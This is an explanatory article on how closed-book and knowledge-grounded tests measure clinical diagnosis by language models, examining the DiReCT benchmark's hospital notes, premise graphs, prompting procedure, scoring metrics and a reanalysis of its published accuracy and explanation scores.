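# Closed-book and knowledge-grounded tests of clinical reasoning in large language models

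## What is the difference between a closed-book and a knowledge-grounded test?

Closed-book and knowledge-grounded tests both measure how well a large language model can diagnose patients. In a closed-book test, the model receives a patient's record and a question, and must answer from what it learned in training. In a knowledge-grounded test, which many researchers call open-book, it also receives medical knowledge, such as the published criteria for a disease. Researchers run both kinds because a model that gets a diagnosis wrong may not know the relevant rule or may have misapplied it, and a closed-book score alone doesn't distinguish between these errors.

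A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers hide words in a very large collection of writing, have the program guess them, and adjust its internal numbers (the weights, or parameters) after each round to improve its later guesses slightly. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates this with a sentence about the birth of Franklin D. Roosevelt in January 1882. A program that can fill in the gaps in that sentence must hold something like the fact in its weights. Researchers call this stored information the model's parametric knowledge. The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the finished model, such as instructions, a question or a patient's note. A model without a search tool can draw only on its weights and prompt, and the tester controls only the prompt.

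### Where the terms come from

The term "closed-book" comes from school examinations. Under the University of Newcastle guidelines cited in *Online open-book examination of undergraduate medical students*, students in an open-book examination may consult class notes, textbooks or other approved material while they answer. Open books tend to raise marks, though not always by much. Joseph, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations*, examined 60 nursing students on the resuscitation of newborns, half of them with books, and found mean scores of 13 with books and 10 without. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, divided the questions in an Imperial College London medical school examination into those that tested recall and those that tested understanding or application. They expected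 internet access to help mainly with recall, and tests of language models rest on much the same expectation.

Roberts and his co-authors at Google extended the term "closed-book" to language models. Until then, most systems for answering questions could consult the relevant text. Some were given the passage that contained the answer. Others searched for it in a collection such as Wikipedia, which Roberts and his co-authors compared to an open-book exam. The researchers instead trained a model called T5 to answer from the question alone, without the documents that came with each set of questions. Larger models recalled more. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a version with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion.

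Roberts and colleagues acknowledged three drawbacks of storing knowledge in a model's weights. Training does not guarantee that a model learns a particular fact, nobody can easily correct or delete a fact stored in the weights, and a model that is unsure tends to invent a plausible answer. All three are good reasons to give a medical model its criteria in writing. The scoring also had a weakness. Among 150 answers that the automatic scorer had rejected, they found 20 that differed from the key only in phrasing, 20 that were right but missing from the key, and 17 to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Scoring diagnoses carries the same risk, since one disease often has several names.

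Closed-book scores depend on the facts a model has stored. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained on anonymised text, which kept them from learning facts about named entities. A version of Llama with three billion parameters answered 40.3% of the questions in one closed-book test of facts after ordinary training, and 3.8% after training on anonymised text. Models that have stored more facts also gain less from reading. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small open models whose training text is public, larger models did better closed-book, and a passage containing the answer brought them a smaller relative improvement. The gain from supplied knowledge therefore depends on the model, and a figure measured on an older model may overstate what a newer one would get.

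### What a tester can supply

In a closed-book test, a model has to recall how the candidate diseases present, choose among them, apply the right criteria to the patient, and name the diagnosis in words the scorer will accept. "Knowledge-grounded" covers several different tests, because each kind of supplied text removes a different part of that work.

| What the tester adds to the case | What the model no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
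|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Recall, choose, apply and name |
| An answer list: the diagnosis names it may use | Find the expected name | Recall the criteria, choose a name, apply the criteria |
| The order of the diagnostic steps | Work out the route from first suspicion to final label | Recall what each step requires, and apply it |
| The criteria for the right disease | Recall findings and thresholds, and mostly also choose the disease | Find the values in the note and apply the criteria |
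| A whole library of guidelines | Recall the criteria | Choose the guideline that fits, and apply it |
| Passages found by a search system | Recall the criteria, if the search succeeds | Judge whether the passages fit, fall back on memory if they do not, and apply the rest |

A few lines of criteria for the right disease can help a model more than a much longer library. Those criteria spare the model most of its work, because with a library it still has to choose the disease.

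The criteria for the right disease are an example of gold knowledge, text that the tester knows in advance to be the right one for the case. In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a case and computes a clinical score, such as an estimate of kidney function. It must extract the patient's values, recall the formula, and do the arithmetic. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) removes the recall step by adding the formula to the prompt, which he calls "open-book prompting". He argues that this step was never worth testing, because no physician memorizes the formula for APACHE-II, a score of how ill an intensive-care patient is. This argument applies less clearly to diagnostic criteria, because physicians do look up thresholds, but most patients would expect them to know what breathlessness and swollen ankles might mean without looking it up.

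In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models incomplete cases and had them ask for the missing findings one at a time before answering. In the open-book condition, the prompt also contained all 59 diagnostic decision trees from a textbook, including the one that the case came from. With three findings missing, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 55.7% in the closed-book condition to 88.4% in the open-book one. Part of the gain came from using the trees to decide what to ask. The model asked for every finding it needed in about a third of the closed-book cases and about 70% of the open-book ones. Huang and colleagues regard this as close to the best result that reference material can produce, since the trees contained the exact wording from which they had built the cases, and a model could get far by matching a case to its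 tree and following the branches.

The medical literature is too large to fit in a prompt, so the usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, a search system selects a few passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The tester then can't be sure that the model was given the right text, so a wrong diagnosis may mean that the search missed the guideline or that the model misread it. Accuracy also depends on how closely a passage fits the question. In *NanoKnow*, the models answered more accurately from the passage that the question writers had used than from a general web page that also contained the answer.

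### An example: heart failure

In an invented note, a 71-year-old woman with long-standing high blood pressure has been short of breath on the stairs for three weeks. She now sleeps on three pillows, and her ankles swell by evening. Her blood level of NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain, is 1,900 pg/mL. An ultrasound scan shows an enlarged left atrium, with a volume index of 41 mL/m², and an ejection fraction of 34%, meaning the main pumping chamber pushes out about a third of its blood with each beat. The expected answer is heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (HFrEF).

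Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *DiReCT*, a benchmark of 511 hospital notes that physicians annotated, set out the criteria for this disease as a sequence:

1. Risk factors, symptoms and signs, such as high blood pressure, breathlessness and ankle swelling, make heart failure suspected.
2. An NT-proBNP above 125 pg/mL, or more than 35 pg/mL of the related marker BNP, makes it strongly suspected.
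3. Abnormal ultrasound findings, such as a left atrial volume index above 34 mL/m², establish heart failure.
4. The ejection fraction decides the subtype: below 40% is HFrEF, 41–49% is "mildly reduced", and above 50% is "preserved".

In a closed-book test, the model has to know that 1,900 is high, that the ejection fraction separates the subtypes, and roughly what the cutoffs are. A current model would probably know all of this, because the case is a textbook one. But it could still lose the point by answering "congestive heart failure", which a physician would call true but incomplete and a scorer looking for HFrEF would mark wrong.

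Three entries in the answer list are subtypes of heart failure. Adding only this list, which states no medical rule, therefore lets the model infer that the expected answer is a subtype and that the ejection fraction is worth checking. Adding the order of the steps also shows that a strong suspicion comes before the diagnosis, but not which blood value justifies that suspicion.

Once the criteria are in the prompt, comparing 34 with 40 is trivial, but the model still has to interpret the note. The criteria include "orthopnoea", breathlessness when lying flat. That word does not appear in the note, so the model has to infer it from the three pillows. Real notes are also much longer than this one, averaging about 1,075 tokens (words or pieces of words) in DiReCT, and the model has to find the decisive number in them. The rule as written also puts an ejection fraction of exactly 40% in no group.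 A physician would classify the patient without noticing the omission, while a model that follows the text literally might stop there. If the model were given a library of criteria instead of a single set, it would first have to decide that the patient has heart failure, since lung and kidney disease can also cause breathlessness and swelling.

The thresholds also change over time. DiReCT's criteria for heart failure follow a 2022 guideline. In June 2026 the main American, European and world heart associations issued a new definition that moves away from strict cutoffs for the ejection fraction and sorts patients into reduced, preserved and improved groups, according to the American College of Cardiology's notice *Updated Global Definition of HF Aims to Improve Prevention, Diagnosis and Treatment* (2026). A closed-book model that has learned the new definition could give an answer that is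 sound today but scored as wrong on the benchmark. Krohn-Grimberghe saw this happen with formulas that exist in several versions, where models recalled a different version from the one the scorer expected. Including the criteria in the prompt prevents this mismatch because the model then has both the medical knowledge it needs and the version used for scoring.

### Two outcomes and the problem of attribution

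Wang and colleagues score a model's diagnosis and its explanation separately, because one can be right when the other is wrong. A model might correctly answer HFrEF for the woman above but cite only her age and her tiredness on the stairs, which would be useless to a physician who wants to check the diagnosis. Or it might pick out the blood test, the scan and the pillows, explain each of them well, and then name the wrong subtype. The first score counts correct diagnoses. The second, explanation match, measures how far the model's evidence and reasons agree with those a physician wrote down for the same note. Giving the model diagnostic criteria could easily raise the second score more than the first, because the criteria contain the reasons the physician worked from. Even a close match does not establish that the model used those reasons to reach its answer.

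The difference between a model's scores with and without supplied knowledge shows what that knowledge contributed only if the two prompts are otherwise the same, and they seldom are. In the heart failure example, the prompt with the criteria also contained the accepted name of the disease, a hint that the answer should be a subtype, an order in which to work, and the edition of the rules that the scorer uses. It was also longer, and in a real test it might well come with different instructions or split the task into several smaller questions. Any of these differences could raise the score of a model that already knew the criteria, and the extra length could lower it. Examinations of people have the same weakness. The Imperial College comparison set students who sat a closed-book exam in 2019 against a different year group who sat theirs remotely, with the internet, during the pandemic in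 2020. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote about their own runs without supplied knowledge, writing that "this comparison is unfair, as the prompts differ".

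## How does a diagnosis test built on a graph of medical premises work?

Wang and colleagues presented the DiReCT benchmark at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They collected hospital notes and built a graph of diagnostic criteria, which physicians followed to explain the diagnosis in each note. The test gives a language model the same task, with or without the criteria in its prompt, and compares its explanation with the physician's.

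### The notes

The 511 notes come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. Each note has a single discharge diagnosis. Wang and colleagues kept six parts of each note: chief complaint, history of the present illness, past medical history, family history, physical examination, and pertinent results, such as blood tests and scans. They left out the social history, which many notes lack, and deleted by hand any statement that revealed the diagnosis.

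The notes are spread unevenly across 25 disease categories in five specialties, with 65 possible final diagnoses. Acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and closely related conditions) account for 65 notes and heart failure for 52, while migraine has four and hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) has two. Five categories, including hypertension and reflux disease, have only one final diagnosis each, so in their 92 notes a model that picks the right category doesn't have to choose a subtype.

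Some notes lacked evidence required for the final diagnosis. In certain pneumonia notes, for example, the sputum culture section was blank, so nothing in the record established that bacteria were the cause. The physicians added one plausible observation to each of 73 incomplete notes. One addition reads "Multiple organisms consistent with Haemophilus influenzae", a bacterium that can cause pneumonia. Wang, Chang and Qian (2025) acknowledge in *MIMIC-IV-Ext-DiReCT*, the official description of the data, that this "compromises the fidelity of our dataset to the original clinical notes". About one note in seven therefore contains a decisive finding that physicians added because the graph requires it. These additions make the notes complete but also easier than the originals, from which a physician had to reach a diagnosis without that finding.

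### The graph

Each disease category has its own graph, which consists of four sets:

- **Diagnoses (D):** the stages of certainty and the final labels, such as "Suspected Heart Failure" and "HFrEF".
- **Premises (P):** medical statements that count toward a diagnosis, such as "NT-proBNP > 125 pg/mL".
- **Supporting edges (S):** links (p, d) from a premise p to the diagnosis d that it supports.
- **Procedural edges (F):** links (d, d′) from one diagnosis to a diagnosis that may come next.

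The full premise graph is k = (D, P, S, F). Removing the premises and their edges leaves the procedural graph, g = (D, F). This graph is a tree that starts from one diagnosis, the root, and branches until it reaches the final diagnoses, or leaves, which have no outgoing procedural edges. Wang and colleagues write K for all 25 premise graphs, G for all 25 procedural graphs, and D\* for the set of 65 leaves.

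The heart failure graph has six diagnoses and five procedural edges:

Suspected Heart Failure → Strongly Suspected Heart Failure → Heart Failure → HFrEF, HFmrEF or HFpEF

HFmrEF and HFpEF are the subtypes with mildly reduced and preserved ejection fraction, respectively. The premises are the criteria listed in the previous section, with those at the root sorted into "Risk Factors", "Symptoms" and "Signs". The invented 71-year-old woman's diagnosis follows a single path until her scan establishes heart failure. The path then forks, and her ejection fraction leads to HFrEF. Other graphs fork sooner. In the stroke graph, "Suspected Stroke" leads directly to either hemorrhagic stroke (a bleed) or ischemic stroke (a blocked vessel).

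Wang and colleagues define a supporting edge as one that links a diagnosis to a "necessary" premise. But the graph lists more than a dozen symptoms under suspected heart failure, and it does not record how many are enough to suspect it, though no patient needs them all. The published versions also differ slightly. For women, the paper lists a left ventricular mass index above 95 g/m² as a sign of heart failure, while the data description lists 95 or above.

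In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues object that UMLS, the best known of the existing general medical graphs, relates only simple terms and contains no test values. They therefore had eight specialists (two each from cardiology, neurology and pulmonology, and one each from gastroenterology and endocrinology) build new graphs. The specialists first laid out the order of the diagnoses and then added the premises. Their sources range from the 1984 criteria for Alzheimer's disease to a 2024 publication on reflux disease. Where the guidelines lacked a premise, physicians supplied it from their own knowledge, sometimes while annotating the notes, so K combines these physicians' reading of the guidelines with their own additions.

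### The reference explanations

Nine physicians annotated the notes, and three senior experts checked the results. The physician annotating a note knew the final diagnosis and went through the premises on the path leading to it. For each premise, the physician looked for matching text in the note, called an observation, and wrote a sentence explaining why it supported the diagnosis at that point in the graph. This produced a triple (o, z, d) of observation, reason and diagnosis. For the woman above, one triple might be "sleeps on three pillows", "breathlessness when lying flat is a common symptom of heart failure", and "Suspected Heart Failure". A note has 8.5 observations on average, and each observation belongs to exactly one diagnosis.

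The physicians had to follow the graph strictly, which keeps nine people's annotations consistent but narrows what counts as a good explanation. For example, a cardiologist might reasonably combine a very high NT-proBNP and a weak heart muscle into one argument for heart failure, whereas the reference places the two findings at different stages.

### How the model works through a note

Wang and colleagues' baseline procedure splits the task among three kinds of prompt, all answered by the same model. Only the second and third kinds include the premises.

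1. **Choosing the category.** The model receives the whole note and the names of the 25 disease categories, with the instruction that "you can only choose one disease from the disease options". It answers with a name, such as "Heart Failure". This prompt is the same whether the model will later receive the premises or not.

2. **Extracting observations.** The model now receives the six parts of the note one at a time. The prompt presents the chosen category as a fact: "The disease for which the patient was admitted to hospital this time is", followed by the name. The model must copy out the passages that point to this disease and give a brief reason for each. In condition K, the prompt also contains all the premises for the category, with the introduction "Here are some premise for the diagnosis of this disease category".

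3. **Moving down the graph.** The model receives the list of extracted observations, but no longer the note, and the names of the diagnoses that come next in the tree. It must choose one and state which observations support it and why. In condition K, it also gets the premises for those diagnoses, which the prompt calls "golden standards to discriminate diseases". The procedure repeats this step from the chosen diagnosis until it reaches a leaf. If no observation supports any of the options, the model must answer "None", and the procedure stops there.

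For heart failure, this comes to ten prompts: one for the category, six for the parts of the note, and three for the moves down the tree. The first two moves offer only one option each, so the model just decides whether the evidence is good enough to continue. Only the third move requires it to choose among diagnoses.

Mistakes early in this sequence are hard to correct. If the model attributes the woman's breathlessness to pneumonia in the first step, the second prompt states that she has pneumonia and, in condition K, includes the criteria for pneumonia. The premises are gold knowledge only if the model has already found the right category without them. If the model misses an observation in the second step, it cannot use it in the third, because it does not see the note again. It also cannot go back up the tree. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 treated a brief loss of vision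 as a criterion for ischemic stroke, though in the graph it supports only a suspicion of stroke. The model gave less weight to a pool of blood deep in the brain, the key sign of a hemorrhagic stroke, and ended on the wrong branch.

Wang and colleagues had tried simpler designs. When they gave a model the whole note and asked for a diagnosis and observations together, it extracted no more than four observations, even when the diagnosis was right. When they asked for the entire path through the graph at once, it mixed up which observations supported which diagnoses. They also tried showing the model its earlier reasoning so that it could revise its steps, but even GPT-4 did not follow the instructions reliably. Splitting the task was a way around the limits of 2024 models, and a current model might not need it.

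### The four conditions

The benchmark defines two tasks, one with G and one with K. Wang and colleagues added two conditions to see what happens without the graph.

| Condition | Names the model receives | Premises | Route to the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, the premise graph | 25 categories, then the next diagnoses in the chosen tree | In the extraction and reasoning prompts | Category first, then down the tree |
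| G, the procedural graph | The same as in K | None | The same as in K |
| D\*, the answer list | All 65 final diagnoses | None | One prompt |
| No knowledge | None | None | One prompt |

K and G are nearly matched prompts, since they follow the same procedure and are meant to differ only in their premises. The premises may change which passages the model extracts in the second step, or they may help it choose between HFrEF and HFpEF in the third. The final accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these effects.

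The prompt for D\* repeats the category prompt word for word, with the 65 final diagnoses in place of the 25 categories. The no-knowledge prompt replaces the list and the instruction about the options with "you can only give one disease name". The no-knowledge condition is the only fully closed-book one of the four. Its prompt does not specify how detailed the name should be, or that "HFrEF" is the expected form. The medical premises, the answer options and the number of steps all differ between this condition and K.

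All the diagnosis prompts open with "Suppose you are one of the greatest AI scientists and medical expert" and "Let us think step by step", but they also forbid any output besides the answer in the required format. In the two single-prompt conditions, the model therefore has nowhere to write its steps and must name the disease at once, whereas in K and G it at least writes down observations and reasons along the way.

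Wang and colleagues report scores for observations and explanations in all four conditions, but the prompts they print for D\* and no knowledge request only the name of a disease. It is therefore unclear how they obtained observations and explanations in those two conditions. The instructions published with their code describe a single switch, which turns the premises on or off and so selects K or G, but no run for the other two conditions. The instructions for *REACT*, a later extension of DiReCT that adds legal cases, describe the same switch and add nothing on this point.

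With G, GPT-4 found 49% of the physicians' observations when it read the note part by part, and 29% when it had to extract everything from the whole note at once. Its scores in the D\* and no-knowledge conditions, 48% and 44%, are closer to the first figure, so Wang and colleagues most likely used part-by-part extraction there too, without the premises. It is less clear which disease name they put into the extraction prompt. If it was the model's own answer, a wrong diagnosis could have distorted the search for evidence. If it was the category from the first step of the baseline, the model had help despite the label "no knowledge".

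### How the scores work

Diagnostic accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of notes for which the model's final diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. For K and G, Wang and colleagues also report how often the model chose the right category.

The other scores compare the physician's set of observations, O, with the model's set, M. The overlap O ∩ M contains the observations that both found, and the union O ∪ M contains those that at least one found. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of observations in it.

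- **Precision** = |O ∩ M| / |M|, the share of the model's observations that the physician also marked.
- **Recall** = |O ∩ M| / |O|, the share of the physician's observations that the model found.
- **Completeness of observations** = |O ∩ M| / |O ∪ M|, which falls both when the model misses evidence and when it adds passages that the physician did not mark.

For the explanations, let m be the number of shared observations for which the model also gave a matching reason and attached the observation to the same diagnosis in the graph. Two scores use this number:

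- **Exp-com** = m / |O ∩ M|, the share of the shared observations that the model explained as the physician did.
- **Exp-all** = m / |O ∪ M|, the same count as a share of all the observations that either of them found.

For any single note with at least one shared observation, Exp-all equals Exp-com multiplied by completeness. A model can therefore get a low Exp-all by reading the note badly or by explaining the right passages badly. Wang and colleagues call both measures "faithfulness", though both measure explanation match.

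Suppose a model in condition G correctly diagnoses the woman with HFrEF, and its explanation compares with a physician's as follows:

| Text in the note | Physician's diagnosis for it | Model's diagnosis for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing high blood pressure | Suspected | – | Missed |
| Short of breath on the stairs | Suspected | Strongly suspected | Shared, wrong stage |
| Sleeps on three pillows | Suspected | – | Missed |
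| Ankles swell by evening | Suspected | Suspected | Shared, but the reason is too vague |
| NT-proBNP 1,900 pg/mL | Strongly suspected | Strongly suspected | Full match |
| Left atrial volume index 41 mL/m² | Heart failure | Heart failure | Full match |
| Ejection fraction 34% | HFrEF | HFrEF | Full match |
| Aged 71 | – | Suspected | Extra |

The physician marked seven observations and the model marked six. Five observations appear in both lists, so the union has eight. The diagnosis is right, so accuracy is 1. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and recall is 5/7, or 0.71. Completeness is 5/8, or 0.63. Three of the five shared observations match in full, so Exp-com is 3/5, or 0.60, and Exp-all is 3/8, or 0.38.

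An Exp-all of 0.38 seems low for an explanation that contains the blood test, the scan and the right subtype. Much of the loss comes from details that a physician might not mind, such as placing the breathlessness one stage too late. Exp-com, by contrast, can be misleadingly high. If the model had cited only the ejection fraction and explained it well, its Exp-com would be 1.00, while completeness and Exp-all would both fall to 1/7, or 0.14. Requiring the diagnosis to match also puts a model without the graph at a disadvantage, since nothing prompts it to use a label such as "Strongly Suspected Heart Failure".

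### The automatic judge

Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that was also among the models they tested, to decide whether differently worded observations, such as "sleeps on three pillows" and "three-pillow orthopnoea", are the same, and whether differently worded reasons are. For observations, they prompted it to judge whether two passages are similar. For reasons, they prompted it to judge whether the two "explain a similar medical diagnosis premise", and gave it five worked examples. In one example, "Possible symptom of HTN" (hypertension) doesn't match the statement that headache is one of its common symptoms, because the shorter text doesn't name the symptom. The vague reason for the swollen ankles in the table would be rejected on the same grounds.

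To check the judge, Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues had three physicians make the same decisions about GPT-4's condition G output for 100 randomly chosen notes. Two observations or reasons counted as a match if at least two physicians said they matched. Llama 3 8B agreed with the physicians on 88.7% of the observations and 80.1% of the reasons. GPT-4 did slightly better as a judge, at 90.2% and 83.6%, but they kept the smaller model because it was cheaper.

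An error in roughly one reason out of five is tolerable when ranking models whose scores are far apart, but it is large when comparing two conditions that differ by a few points. Two of the three physicians were cardiologists and the third was a gastroenterologist, though the notes also covered neurology, pulmonology and endocrinology. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison requires little specialist knowledge, which seems fair for matching passages but less so for matching reasons. The physicians also saw no output from condition K, where a model can reuse the wording of the premises, so their check doesn't show whether the judge accepts reasons more readily when they are phrased like the graph.

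The scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Wang and colleagues rescored two models with GPT-4 instead of Llama 3 8B as the judge, GPT-4 accepted more observations as shared but was stricter about reasons. The Exp-com of Llama 3 70B fell from 0.395 to 0.348, and no score changed by more than 0.05.

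## What changed on DiReCT when knowledge was added, and how much of it was the prompt?

GPT-4 turbo named the right diagnosis for 7.4% of the notes in DiReCT with no knowledge in its prompt, and for 61.1% with the full premise graph. Wang and colleagues published these figures in 2024, along with results for OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Newer models have surpassed all four. On a different test built from MIMIC-IV records, with 19 classes of diagnosis, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) reports accuracies of 82% to 90% for models that see all the information, and the 82% came from a model with only two billion parameters. The DiReCT scores are therefore a poor guide to how well AI diagnoses patients today. They are still useful as a worked example, because the four conditions make it possible to trace where the gain came from.

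| Accuracy of the final diagnosis (%) | No knowledge | D\*, the answer list | G, the procedural graph | K, the premise graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 7.4 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7 | 50.2 | 60.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 5.9 | 22.3 | 45.5 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 7.0 | 36.4 | 34.4 |

### Splitting the gain into steps

From left to right, the conditions bring in the list of names, then the tree with its step-by-step procedure, then the premises. Subtracting neighbouring scores gives the change at each step, in percentage points:

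| Model | List of names | Tree and procedure | Premises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | +56.2 | −2.6 | +0.1 | +53.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | +46.5 | +10.4 | +4.6 | +61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | +16.4 | +23.2 | −4.2 | +35.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +4.7 | +29.4 | −2.0 | +32.1 |

For GPT-4, the list of names accounts for more than the whole gain. The premises added 0.1 points, or half a note out of 511, so the model got about 312 notes right with or without them. Its best score came from a single prompt that listed the names without criteria and left no room for written reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 diagnosed about as well with the list as with K.

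About three quarters of Llama 3 70B's gain came from the list, 17% from the tree and 7% from the premises. It was the only model whose accuracy rose noticeably with the premises, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both lost accuracy. Yet Wang and colleagues write that with K "all models show better diagnostic accuracy". They then name Llama 3 70B in parentheses, so they may have meant only that model, but readers who don't check the table will probably think the claim covers every model.

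The two weaker models gained most from the tree. Llama 3 8B went from 7.0% with the list to 36.4% with G, although G contains no criteria either. Lack of medical knowledge can't explain the 7.0%, because the same model chose the right category from a list of 25 for 57% of the notes. Most categories have only two to four final diagnoses, so a random choice within the right category would be correct almost half the time. At Llama 3 8B's category accuracy, choosing this way would score roughly 27%, nearly four times what the model scored with the list. Most likely the length of the list, or the instruction to answer at once with an exact name, caused the low score. Wang and her co-authors' tables don't show what the model answered instead.

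This split of the gain depends on the order of the steps. The models always received the premises in addition to the tree, so we can't tell how the premises would have affected a model with only the list, or with nothing. The split also counts the list as part of the prompt rather than as knowledge, which is debatable because the names of subtypes contain hints. But the names give no cutoffs, and the effect of listing them is hardly evidence for the value of diagnostic criteria.

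### A free answer and a fixed label

With the no-knowledge prompt, GPT-4 had to give one disease name, which counted only if it matched the reference label exactly. It got about 38 notes right. A program that ignored the notes and always answered with the benchmark's label for gastroesophageal reflux disease would have got 41 right, because all 41 reflux notes share that label. GPT-4's score was lower than that, so it can't measure what the model knew about medicine. In the category step, which involved no premises either, GPT-4 picked the right disease category for 80% of the notes.

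Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to "inconsistent wording of diagnosis names". In a footnote, they call the comparison unfair and say they wanted only to give "a rough idea about the challenge without external knowledge". The scores can support that rough idea, but readers who see 7.4% and 61.1% without the footnote could easily conclude, wrongly, that medical knowledge made GPT-4 eight times as accurate.

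A model can be marked wrong for leaving out the subtype or for using another name for the right disease. Many researchers now avoid the second problem by having a language model compare the model's diagnosis with the reference diagnosis. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 for this because string matching can miss equivalent diagnoses. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) uses GPT-4o, which was 96% accurate in a manual check of 100 cases.

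A more forgiving scorer raises the scores of free answers, though probably not to the level of answers from a list. *MultiDx* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 50 random DiReCT notes without an answer list. It took its evaluation templates from MedCaseReasoning, a benchmark of published case reports whose judge, according to *MedGuideX* (2026), accepts synonyms, abbreviations and close paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1's first answer was right for 29.3% of the notes, and its top ten included the right diagnosis for 47.3%. The comparison with GPT-4's 7.4% doesn't isolate the scorer's effect, because the model and the sample differ too. But 29.3% is less than half of what GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B scored in K. A lenient judge should have brought free answers closer to the K scores if spelling were the whole problem, so missing subtypes probably matter as well.

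### How much of the change is noise

Llama 3 70B chose the right category for 82.2% of the notes without the premises and 78.6% with them. The category prompt and the notes are the same in G and K, so the score shouldn't have changed. Wang and colleagues had set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. Small differences can still arise at that setting, for example from the way a server groups its calculations, but 3.6 points is a net change of about 18 notes. Something else may have differed between the two runs, such as the version of the code or the handling of badly formatted answers.

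Whatever the cause, accuracy on a step that the premises couldn't affect shifted by almost as much as the largest changes in accuracy between G and K. Those were a rise of 4.6 points for Llama 3 70B and a fall of 4.2 points for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's category accuracy also fell, by 2.7 points, while that of GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B changed by less than one point.

The scores are also subject to sampling error, because another set of notes could have been easier or harder. For an accuracy p on n notes, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.61 and n = 511, this is 0.022, so another random sample of the same size would typically give a score about two points higher or lower. Sampling error can't explain the drift in the category step, because both runs used the same notes, but it limits how far any of these scores generalise.

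When two runs are tested on the same notes, the significance of a difference depends on how many notes changed in each direction. Llama 3 70B got about 23 more notes right with the premises. That gain would be convincing if 23 notes improved and none got worse, but it could easily be chance if 123 improved and 100 got worse. The published tables give only the totals, so they don't show how many notes changed each way.

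Dividing the final accuracy by the category accuracy partly corrects for the drift. This gives the share of notes the model diagnosed correctly among those it placed in the right category, which are the only notes for which the right premises were available.

| Model | Right category, G (%) | Right category, K (%) | Right diagnosis among those, G (%) | Right diagnosis among those, K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
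| GPT-4 turbo | 80.4 | 80.8 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | 78.6 | 73.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 67.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 59.7 |

By this measure Llama 3 70B gained about nine points, twice its gain in raw accuracy. Part of that may be an artefact, since the notes it lost in the category step could have been the harder ones. Even so, this is the best evidence in DiReCT that premises can improve a diagnosis. GPT-4 showed no effect, and the two weaker models did slightly worse with the premises.

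GPT-4 may have already learned the criteria, so adding them to the prompt would change little. It may also have failed for reasons that criteria don't fix, such as missing the decisive passage in a long note. GPT-4 misdiagnosed about 199 notes in G, and the premises couldn't have prevented about 100 of these mistakes, which came at the category step, before any premises would appear. The result is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-4 would have performed with criteria from the start, when it was still choosing between categories such as heart failure and pneumonia.

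The average could also hide differences between specialties. In G, GPT-4 was right for 75.3% of the neurology notes but only 45.8% of the cardiology notes. Many cardiology diagnoses depend on numerical thresholds, so cardiology is a natural place to look for a benefit from premises. But Wang and colleagues break the results down by specialty only for G, so the effect of premises can't be compared across specialties.

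### The explanation scores

The premises seem to have done much more for the explanations. Exp-com, the share of shared observations that a model explained as the physician did, rose from G to K by 0.164 for GPT-4 and by 0.140 for Llama 3 70B:

| Exp-com | No knowledge | D\* | G | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 0.047 | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.022 | 0.138 | 0.409 | 0.549 |
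| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.036 | 0.091 | 0.331 | 0.374 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.325 | 0.327 |

Scores vary a lot from note to note, but the standard error of GPT-4's average is below 0.02 in both G and K, so a rise of 0.164 is far too large to be sampling error. GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy stayed the same, so better diagnoses don't explain the rise either.

Completeness of observations fell for all four models when they received the premises, from 0.391 to 0.371 for GPT-4 and from 0.275 to 0.232 for GPT-3.5, so the improvement did not come from a better reading of the notes either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts made instructions harder to follow, or that the models failed to connect a premise with a passage that expressed it in different words. Exp-all, which also penalises missed and surplus observations, therefore remained low even with the premises, at 0.273 for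 GPT-4.

Part of the rise in Exp-com may come from something other than better explanations, because the diagnosis attached to each observation must also match, and it is often an intermediate one. For the invented 71-year-old woman with heart failure, six of the seven reference observations belong to "Suspected Heart Failure", "Strongly Suspected Heart Failure" or "Heart Failure", and only the ejection fraction belongs to HFrEF. The answer list doesn't include the intermediate names. A model that found all seven observations and explained each one perfectly, but attached them all to HFrEF, would get an Exp-com of 1/7, or 0.14.

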